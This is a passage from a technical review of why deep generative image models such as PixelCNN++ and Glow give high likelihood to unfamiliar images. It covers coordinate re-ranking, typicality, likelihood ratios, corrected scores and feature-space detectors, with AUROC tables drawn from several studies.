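|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 10.04 |

The chance of waiting longer than 3 is about 5% whether we record x or z. On the z scale, all these waits fall in an interval only 0.0025 long, so their density is very high. A one-sided test flags long waits if it uses x and short waits if it uses z, even though both densities are exact.

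Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can reshape an exact density in any number of dimensions, provided the density is positive everywhere. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates, altering only one coordinate, that makes the exact density equal to that score at every point. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A Gaussian stays the same Gaussian, with the same entropy, so the swap also misleads the two-sided typicality test.

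Le Lan and Dinh base their argument on an explicit principle that, with unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how we encode it. They compare this to classification, where a perfect classifier for images also gives a perfect classifier for encrypted images, since we can decrypt them first. They argue that pixel values already reflect choices about sensors, processing and downsampling, so we can't dismiss other encodings as contrived by calling pixels the natural one.

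A rough calculation shows how much such a choice can matter. Cameras usually store something close to the square root of the light intensity. If v is a stored value between 0 and 1, the intensity is v², and switching from stored values to intensities divides the density by 2v for each colour value. The density of an image with all its values near 0.1 therefore rises by a factor of eight per colour value relative to that of an image with values near 0.8. That is 3 bits per dimension, more than three times the likelihood gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs under PixelCNN++.

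House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average brightness, so this change would barely affect their ranking. The re-ranking argument shows that an exact density alone doesn't guarantee low likelihood for unfamiliar images, but it doesn't explain why house numbers in particular score high with ordinary pixel values.

### What remains for discrete probabilities

PixelCNN++ gives each of the 256^3072 possible images a probability instead of a density, so an invertible recoding doesn't change any image's probability. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not carry over directly to this case. But the probabilities still depend on which inputs we count as different.

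They illustrate this with a source of single pixels. About one pixel in 1,001 is white, and almost all the others are spread evenly over 1,000 dark shades (ten levels for each of the three colours), so white is as probable as any particular dark shade. One pixel in 10,000 is a slightly lighter grey. A likelihood test flags only the grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones. If we counted all the dark shades as black, white would be a thousand times less probable than black.

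Rounding in a camera involves the same kind of choice. If cameras stored light intensity in 256 equal steps, one step would cover several of today's dark levels but only part of a bright one. Dark images would gain probability over bright ones by about the same factor as in the calculation with densities. But this recoding merges some colours and splits others, so the two versions of an image contain different information. The principle that invertible recodings should not matter therefore doesn't apply, which makes the case against PixelCNN++ weaker than the case against Glow.

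Theis gives a discrete example that needs no recoding. A program simulates tosses of a fair coin, so every sequence of N tosses has probability 2^(−N). The exact model gives ten zeros the same probability as 1100010100, and both are in the typical set, which contains every sequence. Counting the ones would show that the ten zeros are unusual. But if we tested for enough such features, we would reject everything, because every sequence has some unusual feature.

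### Points outside the support

*Machine Learning* (2025), a broad review, states without qualification that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection. Zhang and colleagues would add an exception for points outside the support of the data distribution, where the density is zero. Changing coordinates divides the density by a stretching factor, which leaves zero unchanged, so these points can never rank above points inside the support. If the source of CIFAR-10 cannot produce a house number, an exact model will detect every house number in any coordinates.

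Le Lan and Dinh's theorems exclude this case by assuming a density that is positive everywhere. They defend the assumption by pointing out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs gives every possible image a positive density. They also argue that people often look for anomalies that the normal source occasionally produces.

The first defence is correct but matters little in practice for house numbers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one colour level, and the closest photograph the source can produce differs from a given house number by 20 levels at every colour value. The density at the house number is then lower than at a typical noisy photograph by a factor of about e^200 per colour value, or nearly 290 bits. A change of coordinates could still reverse the ranking, but it would have to compress the space around the house number by that much in every dimension,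 whereas the camera's square-root curve changed the comparison by 3 bits.

The second defence is stronger, but it changes the task. Finding rare faults among one factory's products is different from finding images that come from a different source than the training data, such as house numbers.

### Sources that no single score can detect

Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector can work for every new source, even with exact knowledge of the training source P. A detector gives each image one score, and many images usually share the same score. A new source Q can therefore have the same distribution of scores as P while producing the images that share a score in different proportions. Any threshold then flags the same share of images from Q as from P, so the AUROC is 0.5.

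Their example uses a Gaussian in two dimensions, with mean zero and variance one in each. The log-density depends only on the distance from the centre. They create two other sources by moving each point to a new place at the same distance:

- For Q, they flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. Every point then lies in the upper right or lower left quarter of the plane.
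- For R, they move every point onto the diagonal line through the upper right quarter.

On a plot, samples from R form a line and samples from P form a round cloud, but the exact log-density of P has the same distribution for all three sources. The typicality test can't separate them either, because it also uses only the density. A score based on the difference between the two coordinates would detect R easily but miss other sources. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the result by proving that several different sources can have the same distribution of scores, so the score can't distinguish them from each other either.

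The theorem applies to detectors that judge one image at a time, and a few draws from R, taken together, would be enough to distinguish it from P. It also lets an opponent design R after seeing the score. When the score is the exact likelihood, the undetectable sources produce only images that P can also produce. A source of house numbers would not be undetectable if those images lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, so the theorem is compatible with the misestimation view. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to argue that researchers should say which OOD sources a detector is meant to catch, since no detector can catch them all.

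### When the two sources overlap

When the supports of the training distribution and the unfamiliar distribution overlap, perfect detection is impossible because some images could have come from either. Zhang and colleagues also show that, in this case, an exact model of the training data may be worse at detecting unfamiliar images than an inaccurate one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow the same distribution centred at 2. The ratio of the OOD density to the training density is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags large values of x. Its AUROC is 0.921. A detector that uses the exact training density gives −2 and 2 the same score, because that density is symmetric around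 0, even though the ratio is about 3,000 times as high at 2 as at −2. This lowers the AUROC to 0.855.

Now suppose the model is a bell curve with the right width but possibly the wrong centre. The second column measures the error as the model's KL divergence from the true distribution.

| Centre of the model | Extra bits per data point | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.500 |
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.855 |
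| −1 | 0.72 | 0.919 |
| −3 | 6.5 | 0.921 |

As Li and colleagues point out, detection keeps improving as the centre moves towards minus infinity, while the fit gets worse without limit. The models centred at 1 and −1 have the same average log-likelihood on new samples from the training distribution, so we can't tell from that average that one is a good detector and the other is no better than guessing.

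Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, a model proportional to p(x) / q(x), where q is the density of the OOD source, ranks points as well as any detector can. This model normally differs from the exact density p. They present the difference as an awkward consequence of the typicality view, which assumes that house numbers lie within the support of CIFAR-10. But the bell curves show that the difference is an ordinary consequence of overlap, and it doesn't make overlap less likely.

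### Experiments with a known truth

Two groups used a trained model in place of the true distribution. They trained a second model on images generated by the first and compared the two models' likelihoods.

Wang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, with its usual settings for CIFAR-10, on 80,000 images generated by a variational autoencoder that had been trained on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder generates an image by drawing a code of 64 numbers from a standard Gaussian and decoding it. To make OOD images, they set half of each code to zero before decoding it. The Gaussian is densest at zero, so these images should have a higher likelihood than ordinary samples under the autoencoder, which is the true model of the training data. A lower bound on that likelihood was higher for the OOD images, and PixelCNN++ also gave them a higher likelihood.

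In this experiment, PixelCNN++ correctly gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihood, and a one-sided test would have failed even with the exact distribution. Wang and colleagues also trained an energy-based model, which scores each image as a whole. It also rated the unfamiliar images as more likely, but its scores for the two groups overlapped much more than the true scores did. Some energy-based models were known to give house numbers a lower likelihood than photographs. When Wang and colleagues trained the same type of model on real CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.529, compared with 0.16 for PixelCNN++. The experiment suggests that a better AUROC of this kind can come from the model's own bias rather than from more accurate likelihoods.

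It is harder to draw conclusions about house numbers. Wang and colleagues chose images that they expected the true model to rate highly, and made them with the same decoder as the training images. Setting half the code to zero may also have made the pictures plainer, in which case PixelCNN++ would have ranked them correctly only because it generally gives simple images higher likelihood. Wang and colleagues conjecture that, in other settings, autoregressive models could make errors like those of the energy-based model. They could not swap the roles and use the energy-based model as the source, because there is no reliable way to sample from it.

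In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a published Glow as the source, the undertrained copy detected CelebA faces slightly better than the true density did. The copy was also smaller, with 8 layers in each of its three blocks instead of 32. Here an inaccurate model beat the exact one, as the theory allows. But the gain in AUROC is only 0.02 and comes from one pair of models and one OOD dataset, so it doesn't suggest that poor training usually helps.

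Zhang and colleagues tested only faces, but their experiment also has an implication for house numbers. Every trained model is an exact model of its own samples. The published Glow averages 3.45 bits per dimension on its samples, and the smaller Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues averaged 2.389 on SVHN. If the published model scores SVHN similarly, it gives house numbers a higher likelihood, on average, than the images it generates. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST also gave OOD images higher likelihoods than its own samples.

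For some sources of images, then, an exact model does not solve the problem. It is still unknown whether real photographs are such a source. The autoencoder and Glow both give a positive density to every possible image, so the supports overlap by design, and neither experiment can test the claim that CIFAR-10's true distribution gives house numbers a probability of zero.

### Half of a ratio

Li and colleagues direct most of their criticism at detectors built from image classifiers, but they apply the same reasoning to density models. A detector should estimate the probability that an image is OOD, given the image. Let α be the share of OOD images among all inputs, and let r(x) = p_ood(x) / p(x) be the ratio of the OOD source's density to the training source's. Bayes' rule then gives

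p(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · r(x)))

This probability rises with r, so ranking images by r is the same as ranking them by how likely they are to be OOD. An exact model of the training data gives only the denominator of r. Theis similarly objects that a likelihood measures how probable an image is if it came from P, when we want to know how probable it is that the image came from P.

The ratio also removes the problem with coordinates. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels.

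Li and colleagues tested how a model's fit to its data relates to its ability to detect unfamiliar images, using three kinds of model. The first was a density model of features, the numbers that an image classifier computes just before it chooses a label. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, with one component per class, to the features of ImageNet photographs. Then they gradually replaced the measured covariances with an identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. As they did this, the model fit new ImageNet photographs steadily worse but got steadily better at detecting pictures from classes outside the training set.

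The second model was RealNVP, the flow that Kirichenko and colleagues studied. It was trained in several sizes on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The versions with the worst likelihoods were poor at detecting unfamiliar images. As the likelihood improved, the AUROC rose at first and later fell.

The third was a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator that works on a compressed version of the image. Li and colleagues used a published model for ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. As the score, they used its training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score detected photographs of plant and animal species reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures. When they added noise to texture pictures, the model could often restore them accurately, although its developers had not trained it on that dataset. Similarly, PixelCNN++ predicts the pixels of house numbers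 well. However, because the score only approximates a bound, the failure doesn't show how an exact likelihood would have performed.

These results show that a better fit can come with worse detection, but none of the three models was close to exact, so we can't infer from the results how an exact model would perform.

Li and colleagues also give a discrete example in which an exact model is poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Half of a collection is dogs, split equally among 1,000 breeds, and the other half is cats, split equally among 10. A model of the breeds correctly gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. But someone who wants to detect other animals has no reason to treat dogs as more suspicious than cats, and would do better with a model that only distinguishes the two species. As with the white and black pixels, which inputs seem unusual depends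 on which differences we decide to count.

### When low likelihood is the best possible score

The theorem in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Järve, Haavel and Kull, seems to imply the opposite, because it shows that low likelihood is the best possible score for detecting uniformly distributed OOD data. Bishop had already shown that a threshold on the density gives the best decision in this case. Järve and colleagues extend his result to the whole ranking, and so to the AUROC.

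The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on testing one hypothesis against another. For any rate of false alarms, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio r(x) catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs. If the OOD density is a constant c, then

r(x) = c / p(x)

and the inputs with the highest ratio are exactly those with the lowest training density. The OOD density doesn't have to be constant for this to work. It is enough that it depends on x only through p(x) and that the ratio falls as p(x) rises. If the OOD density is proportional to the square root of p(x), for instance, low likelihood is still the best score. If it is proportional to p(x)², the ratio is proportional to p(x), and the best detector flags the most probable inputs.

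Li et al. and Järve et al. can therefore both be right, because they start from the same ratio. Järve et al. assume that its numerator, the OOD density, is constant, while Li et al. point out that we usually don't know it. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman et al., 2026) also derives the ratio as the optimal score, whether one limits the rate of one kind of error or weighs both kinds against each other. In the example with two bell curves, the exact training density falls short of the best AUROC because the OOD density is far from uniform.

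The theorem also clarifies the re-ranking argument. A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another, so choosing coordinates amounts to guessing where the OOD data are. For the waiting times, a uniform distribution of z = e^(−2x) corresponds to a density of 2e^(−2x) for x, which is concentrated on short waits. If the OOD data follow this density, the test on z is right to flag short waits.

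Järve and colleagues suspect that one can always find coordinates in which OOD data are uniform, but they leave the proof to future work. Le Lan and Dinh describe a standard construction that turns almost any distribution into a uniform one, which makes this plausible. But the construction requires knowing the distribution of the OOD data, and anyone who knows that could compute the ratio directly.

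With ordinary pixel values, uniformly distributed images are static, and PixelCNN++ detects static almost perfectly, as the theorem suggests a good model should. But the smaller PixelCNN++ that Wang and colleagues tested had an AUROC of only 0.11 on SVHN. Images of house numbers are smooth and make up a tiny part of the space of images, so the theorem gives no reason to expect low likelihood to be the best score for detecting them.

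The numerator is irrelevant only when the denominator is zero. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers zero probability, the ratio is infinite for every house number, however the house numbers are distributed, and an exact model would be enough to detect them. If the true probability is tiny but positive, an exact model could still rank house numbers either above or below photographs.

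## Can corrected scores or learned features make likelihood reliable?

Nobody has an exact model of photographs, so a working detector must use a trained one. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is the trained model or only the score they compute from it. Umapathi and colleagues think that PixelCNN++ learns enough to recognise unfamiliar images but that the total likelihood doesn't reflect this. If so, a better score from the same network should fix the problem. But if the network never learned what sets its training images apart, no score computed from it can make up for that, and a detector needs a different model or a different representation of the image.

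### Corrected scores on the same models

Most groups test a new score on their own networks, which makes the published AUROCs hard to compare. Wang and colleagues computed several scores from the same PixelCNN++ and PixelSNAIL models: the plain likelihood, its distance from the median in either direction (the two-sided test), the likelihood corrected for compressed size (the complexity ratio), and their own white-noise test of the prediction errors. The table gives AUROCs, and the last row averages each column.

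| Training images | OOD images | Plain likelihood | Two-sided | Complexity ratio | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
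| Average | | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

All three corrections are much better than the plain likelihood on average, but none is best everywhere. The complexity ratio is almost perfect for CelebA but worse than guessing for TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10. The two-sided test is the only one that works well for TinyImageNet against SVHN. Choosing the best score would require knowing which unfamiliar images to expect.

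The ranking also depends on the model and the test images. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10, on ten sources of OOD images. This time the complexity ratio had the best average rank, ahead of the white-noise test, and the background ratio of Ren and colleagues came third. The background ratio scored 0.92 on ImageNet photographs and 0.89 on faces, but only 0.04 on squares of a single colour, below the plain likelihood's 0.09.

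They had to use the smaller network because, with the standard one, the background ratio flagged new CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar, with an AUROC above 0.9. Overfitting is a likely reason. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood removes most of the total, so a slight preference for the training images makes up a larger part of the remainder.

Some corrections also fail when the model changes. With a variational autoencoder, the background ratio had an AUROC of 0.96 on SVHN but 0.08 on ImageNet photographs and 0.00 on random noise. WAIC, the ensemble score that had worked well for Choi and colleagues, had an AUROC of only 0.14 on SVHN.

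### Stirring and shaking against other corrections

Umapathi and colleagues compared methods more broadly, on 72 pairs of datasets. Their scores measure how much likelihood an image loses when it is turned or mirrored ("stirring") or cut up and rearranged ("shaking"). The table shows how much higher their average AUROC was than each alternative's. The percentages are presumably relative gains.

| Compared with | Stirring, greyscale | Stirring, colour | Shaking, greyscale | Shaking, colour |
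|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 14% | 57% | 14% | 47% |
| Complexity ratio, PNG | 6% | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| Complexity ratio, best of three compressors | 2% | 5% | 2% | −2% |
| Background ratio | 48% | 80% | 49% | 69% |

The complexity ratio comes close to both new scores when it uses the best of three compressors. It is also faster, taking 4.7 milliseconds per image against 14 for stirring and 18 for shaking, because the network scores only one version of the image.

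Judging by these averages, the background ratio did worse than no correction. It also did worse than Ren and colleagues had reported, which Umapathi and colleagues attribute to their own simpler architecture, with two layers per block. The noise used to train the background model may also matter. Umapathi and colleagues replaced 30% of the values in colour images, whereas Wang and colleagues tried three levels and found 10% best for CIFAR-10. Even with that setting, Wang's group reached only 0.79 on SVHN.

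The comparison also gives stirring and shaking a small advantage, because both first flag any image with a very low plain likelihood. Umapathi and colleagues describe no such filter for the competing scores. On medical images (chest X-rays and photographs of the retina), the average gain over plain likelihood was only about 4%.

### What a successful correction proves

Each correction came from an explanation for the high likelihoods, and its success seems to support that explanation. The complexity ratio fits the view that simple images score high under any model. Stirring, shaking and the background ratio fit the view that local prediction dominates the likelihood. The two-sided and white-noise tests came from the typicality argument.

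All of these scores help distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but they can't all have isolated the cause of SVHN's high likelihood. SVHN's house numbers differ from the CIFAR-10 photographs in smoothness, contrast and compressibility at once, so a score that responds to any of these differences can separate the two datasets, whether or not that difference raised the likelihood.

The compression results of Serrà and colleagues illustrate this. Flagging the most compressible images would give an AUROC of 0.923 on SVHN, almost the same as the 0.929 of their corrected score, without any model of CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, the same rule gives only 0.643, against 0.870 for the corrected score, so the model contributes something there.

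The white-noise test raises a similar doubt. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the errors of a linear model, which corresponds to a multivariate Gaussian, the average score over the six pairs in the first table was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the deep autoregressive models. A Gaussian can't represent a frog or a face, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that PixelCNN++ has learned what such things look like.

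### Different content, similar texture

Wang and colleagues therefore designed a harder test, in which the unfamiliar images differ in content but hardly in texture. They used CIFAR-10 as the training set and part of CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so their images were collected and scaled in similar ways. The team removed all vehicles and all creatures except insects from CIFAR-100, because these overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes. The remaining images include flowers, furniture and trees.

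| Model | Plain likelihood | Two-sided | Complexity ratio | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian | 0.56 | 0.59 | – | 0.60 |
| Variational autoencoder, 64-number code | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Variational autoencoder, 512-number code | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Every PixelCNN++ score fell between 0.49 and 0.61, no better than the Gaussian's. The smaller PixelCNN++ gave similar results, and its background ratio had an AUROC of 0.45. Since the same corrections had done well against house numbers and faces, much of their earlier success must have come from low-level differences between the datasets.

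This weakens the claim that PixelCNN++ holds the needed information but doesn't refute it, because another score might still extract what these four miss. Umapathi and colleagues did not test stirring on CIFAR-100, so we don't know whether it would do better.

The 0.84 in the table shows that a generative model can detect the change in content without class labels. Wang and colleagues got this result by subtracting the autoencoder's reconstruction from each image, fitting a linear model to the remainder and running the white-noise test on that. An autoencoder trained on animals and vehicles probably leaves more structure in the remainder when it reconstructs a flower. But the method is not a general solution. With the same autoencoder, it reached only 0.64 on CelebA, which PixelCNN++ had separated from CIFAR-10 at 0.97.

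In the team's three tests with BigGAN pictures, the training images were blends of the two OOD classes, and the plain likelihood of PixelCNN++ had AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.57. When the familiar and unfamiliar images had similar textures, the unfamiliar ones no longer scored higher, but the likelihood barely separated the two groups.

### Density in the features of a classifier

*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that generative models still do worse at OOD detection than dedicated discriminative models, which learn to tell classes apart. This gap suggests estimating the density of a classifier's features instead of pixels, because features tend to reflect what an image shows more than its fine texture.

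In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull took ResNet-18 classifiers that others had trained with labels, and fitted a diffusion model to the features of the training images. They used the diffusion model to compute two scores. The first is the log-likelihood of an image's feature vector. The second is the density at the noise vector reached by following the model's path from that feature vector.

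They compared these scores with six leading detectors that use the same classifiers, and with simpler density models such as a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features. In the table, "near" OOD images are photographs that resemble the training set but show other classes, while "far" OOD images, such as digits and textures, are more obviously different. The last column gives the best result among the six detectors for each row.

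| Training images | OOD images | Likelihood | Density of noise vector | Gaussian | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

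For CIFAR-10, the improvement over pixel models is large. The likelihood of the features had an AUROC of 0.93 on SVHN and 0.86 on all of CIFAR-100, compared with about 0.16 and 0.52 for PixelCNN++.

Much of the performance comes from the classifier, which learned from labels which differences matter, while PixelCNN++ had no labels. A much simpler detector, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in the same feature space, reached 0.93 and 0.90 on the same two datasets. Good features therefore help, but these results give no reason to prefer scoring images by density rather than distance. Järve and colleagues did not train the same kind of diffusion model on pixels, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the model.

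On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the likelihood was close to chance at detecting near-OOD images, and the Gaussian did better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for so many classes. The result shows that a density can fail in feature space too, even when the same features contain enough information for other detectors to work.

They also tested a score based on how well the diffusion model removes noise when given each of the classifier's five most probable labels. It was much steadier, with 0.81 and 0.86 on ImageNet-200. However, it is not a likelihood, and it uses the labels a second time.

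### Autoregressive models of DINOv3 features

A 2026 experiment comes closer to a direct comparison of pixels with features. Erdil, Schulthess and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, used features from DINOv3, a large vision network that learns from images without labels. It divides an image into patches and describes each patch with a vector, which has 384 numbers in the version they used. They then trained a network much like PixelCNN to predict each patch's vector from the patches above it and to its left:

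p(F) = ∏ p(F_ij | earlier patches)

F is the whole grid of vectors, and F_ij is the vector in row i and column j. Each factor is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a kind of bell curve for directions. Its width is the same for every patch, so the score depends only on the angle between the predicted and actual vectors. PixelCNN++, by contrast, can raise the likelihood of an easy pixel by predicting a narrow distribution.

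The task also differs, because Erdil and colleagues located lesions within medical images instead of telling two datasets apart. They trained on normal images and scored each patch of a new image by its negative log-likelihood, without adding the scores into a likelihood for the whole image. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve in per cent, which suits rare targets because false alarms reduce it sharply. "Dilated" filters have gaps between their weights, so they reach more distant patches.

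| Images | Pixels | Features | Features, dilated filters | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 11.0 | 57.9 | 73.9 | 69.5 |
| Liver CT | 4.1 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 25.3 |
| Retina scans | 15.1 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 73.8 |

Replacing pixels with features improved the result on all three datasets, by a factor of about five for brain scans and four for retinal images. This is good evidence that the representation matters, at least for finding local abnormalities. The DINOv3 features also carry information from a very large collection of other images, which a network trained only on brain scans doesn't have.

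The local prediction problem remained, however. On brain scans, the version with ordinary filters performed best early in training and then got worse. Erdil and colleagues think it learned to fill in each patch from its immediate neighbours, which works inside a tumour as well as in healthy tissue. Dilated filters made this harder and raised the score from 57.9 to 73.9. They did not help with the liver or the retina, where nearby patches seem more informative than distant ones.

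The brain result may somewhat overstate how well the method detects tumours. In the benchmark, every slice without a marked tumour counts as normal, so slices through the centre of the brain are rare in training and common among the abnormal images. The method also did well on VisA, a collection of images of industrial objects with defects, scoring 43.8 against 44.5 for the best competitor. Its practical advantage is speed, since it took about 15 milliseconds per retina image, compared with 585 for a method that searches a store of DINOv3 features.

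### Several measurements from one model

Another response is to keep the generative model but use more than one measurement. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) takes two from a diffusion model trained only on familiar images. It adds noise to the test image, uses the model to remove it, and measures the reconstruction error. It also shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds.

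They explain why the reconstruction error is not enough. Let D_q be the average error of the best possible denoiser for the OOD source, and D_p the same for the training source. If the model is the best denoiser for its training source, then

average error on OOD images − average error on familiar images = (D_q − D_p) + mismatch

The mismatch is never negative, but D_q − D_p is negative for OOD images that are easy to denoise, and this difference can outweigh the mismatch. The entropy argument about likelihood has the same form.

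The layer's response can still be informative when this happens. Suppose the training data lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD data lie halfway between them. With enough noise, a point could have come from either sheet, so the model predicts a point near the middle, and its error is smaller for the OOD data. The model's output is then especially sensitive to small input changes that move a point from one sheet toward the other, and this sensitivity is higher on average for the OOD data.

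Javid and colleagues choose the layer and the weight of each measurement using only familiar images. For example, they check how well a layer's response separates those images from rotated and flipped copies. They tested the method on all 12 ordered pairs of four datasets. The table shows five of these pairs and the average of all 12. EigenScore, which also measures the denoiser's uncertainty, was the strongest competitor.

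| Training images | OOD images | Diffusion likelihood | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.545 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.481 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.484 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.584 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

Without using labels, DUO detects CIFAR-100 images under a CIFAR-10 model far better than any PixelCNN++ score. This supports the idea that a generative model can contain information about content that its likelihood doesn't reflect. But no single score works for every pair of datasets yet. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, DUO is barely better than guessing at detecting faces, although another diffusion method, DiffPath, reached 0.887 on that pair.

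Correcting the diffusion likelihood for complexity did not help here, although the same correction had worked well with PixelCNN++. The average fell slightly, from 0.584 to 0.576. Diffusion likelihood results need some caution because they depend heavily on the model and the calculation method. Kamkari and colleagues had measured 0.064 for a diffusion model on SVHN, where Javid and colleagues report 0.545.

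In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026) use many likelihoods from one probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a distribution over many variables from sums and products of simpler ones. Each node gives the probability of some subset of the variables, such as a group of pixels, and the last node gives the likelihood of the whole image. Their test averages the likelihood at each of many nodes over a batch of images, then measures how far these averages are from the values the circuit predicts.

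They trained circuits on one class at a time and used the other classes as OOD data. The table shows the share of OOD batches each test flagged when the images were black-and-white MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. All the tests had a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Images in batch | Many node likelihoods | Total likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 50% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 91% | 94% |
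| 100 | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The node likelihoods contain useful information that the total likelihood loses for batches of ten or more, but they are worse than the total for a single image. On five collections of tabular data, the gain at a batch size of ten was larger, with 72% detected compared with 28% for the total likelihood. However, no test detected more than 12% of single OOD examples.

Large batches also expose the model's own errors, because a large enough batch reveals even a small difference between the model and the source of its training images. With 1,000 images per batch, the new test wrongly flagged 18% of the familiar batches of small digits, compared with 48% for the total likelihood and 57% for typicality. The new test's false-alarm rate rose to 82% at the full 28 × 28 pixels, where the circuit fits the digits less exactly. Bhumika and colleagues did not test colour photographs.

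### Models that predict image tokens

Current autoregressive image generators usually predict tokens rather than pixels. A separate network, the tokeniser, first converts the image into a short sequence of tokens, each an entry in a fixed codebook, and a transformer then predicts them. LlamaGen predicts the tokens one at a time, row by row, much as PixelCNN++ predicts pixels. Visual autoregressive (VAR) models predict a coarse version of the whole image first and then finer ones. Since tokens leave out some fine detail, their likelihood might depend less on texture.

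A literature search found no test of whether the likelihoods of LlamaGen, VAR or similar models separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Researchers have used these models' token probabilities for related tasks. *PRADA* (2025) recognises images that such a model generated by comparing each token's probability with and without the prompt or class label. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) classifies images, and *ICAS* (2025) detects whether an image was in the training set. Success at these tasks doesn't imply success at OOD detection. For example, a classifier compares the probabilities of the same image under different labels, so anything that makes the image easy to predict under every label cancels out.

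The closest test, *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* (2022), is older and concerns medical scans. It trained a tokeniser and a transformer on three-dimensional images, and multiplied the token probabilities to get a likelihood for the whole scan. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes the method as effective at detecting corrupted head scans and scans of other organs. It adds that the results are sensitive to how strongly the tokeniser compresses the scan, and that a diffusion model's reconstruction error later did better in the same experiment.

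Telling head scans from scans of other organs is much easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, so this result provides little evidence about photographs. The entropy argument also applies to tokens, because unfamiliar images whose tokens are easy enough to predict can still get a higher likelihood than the training images.
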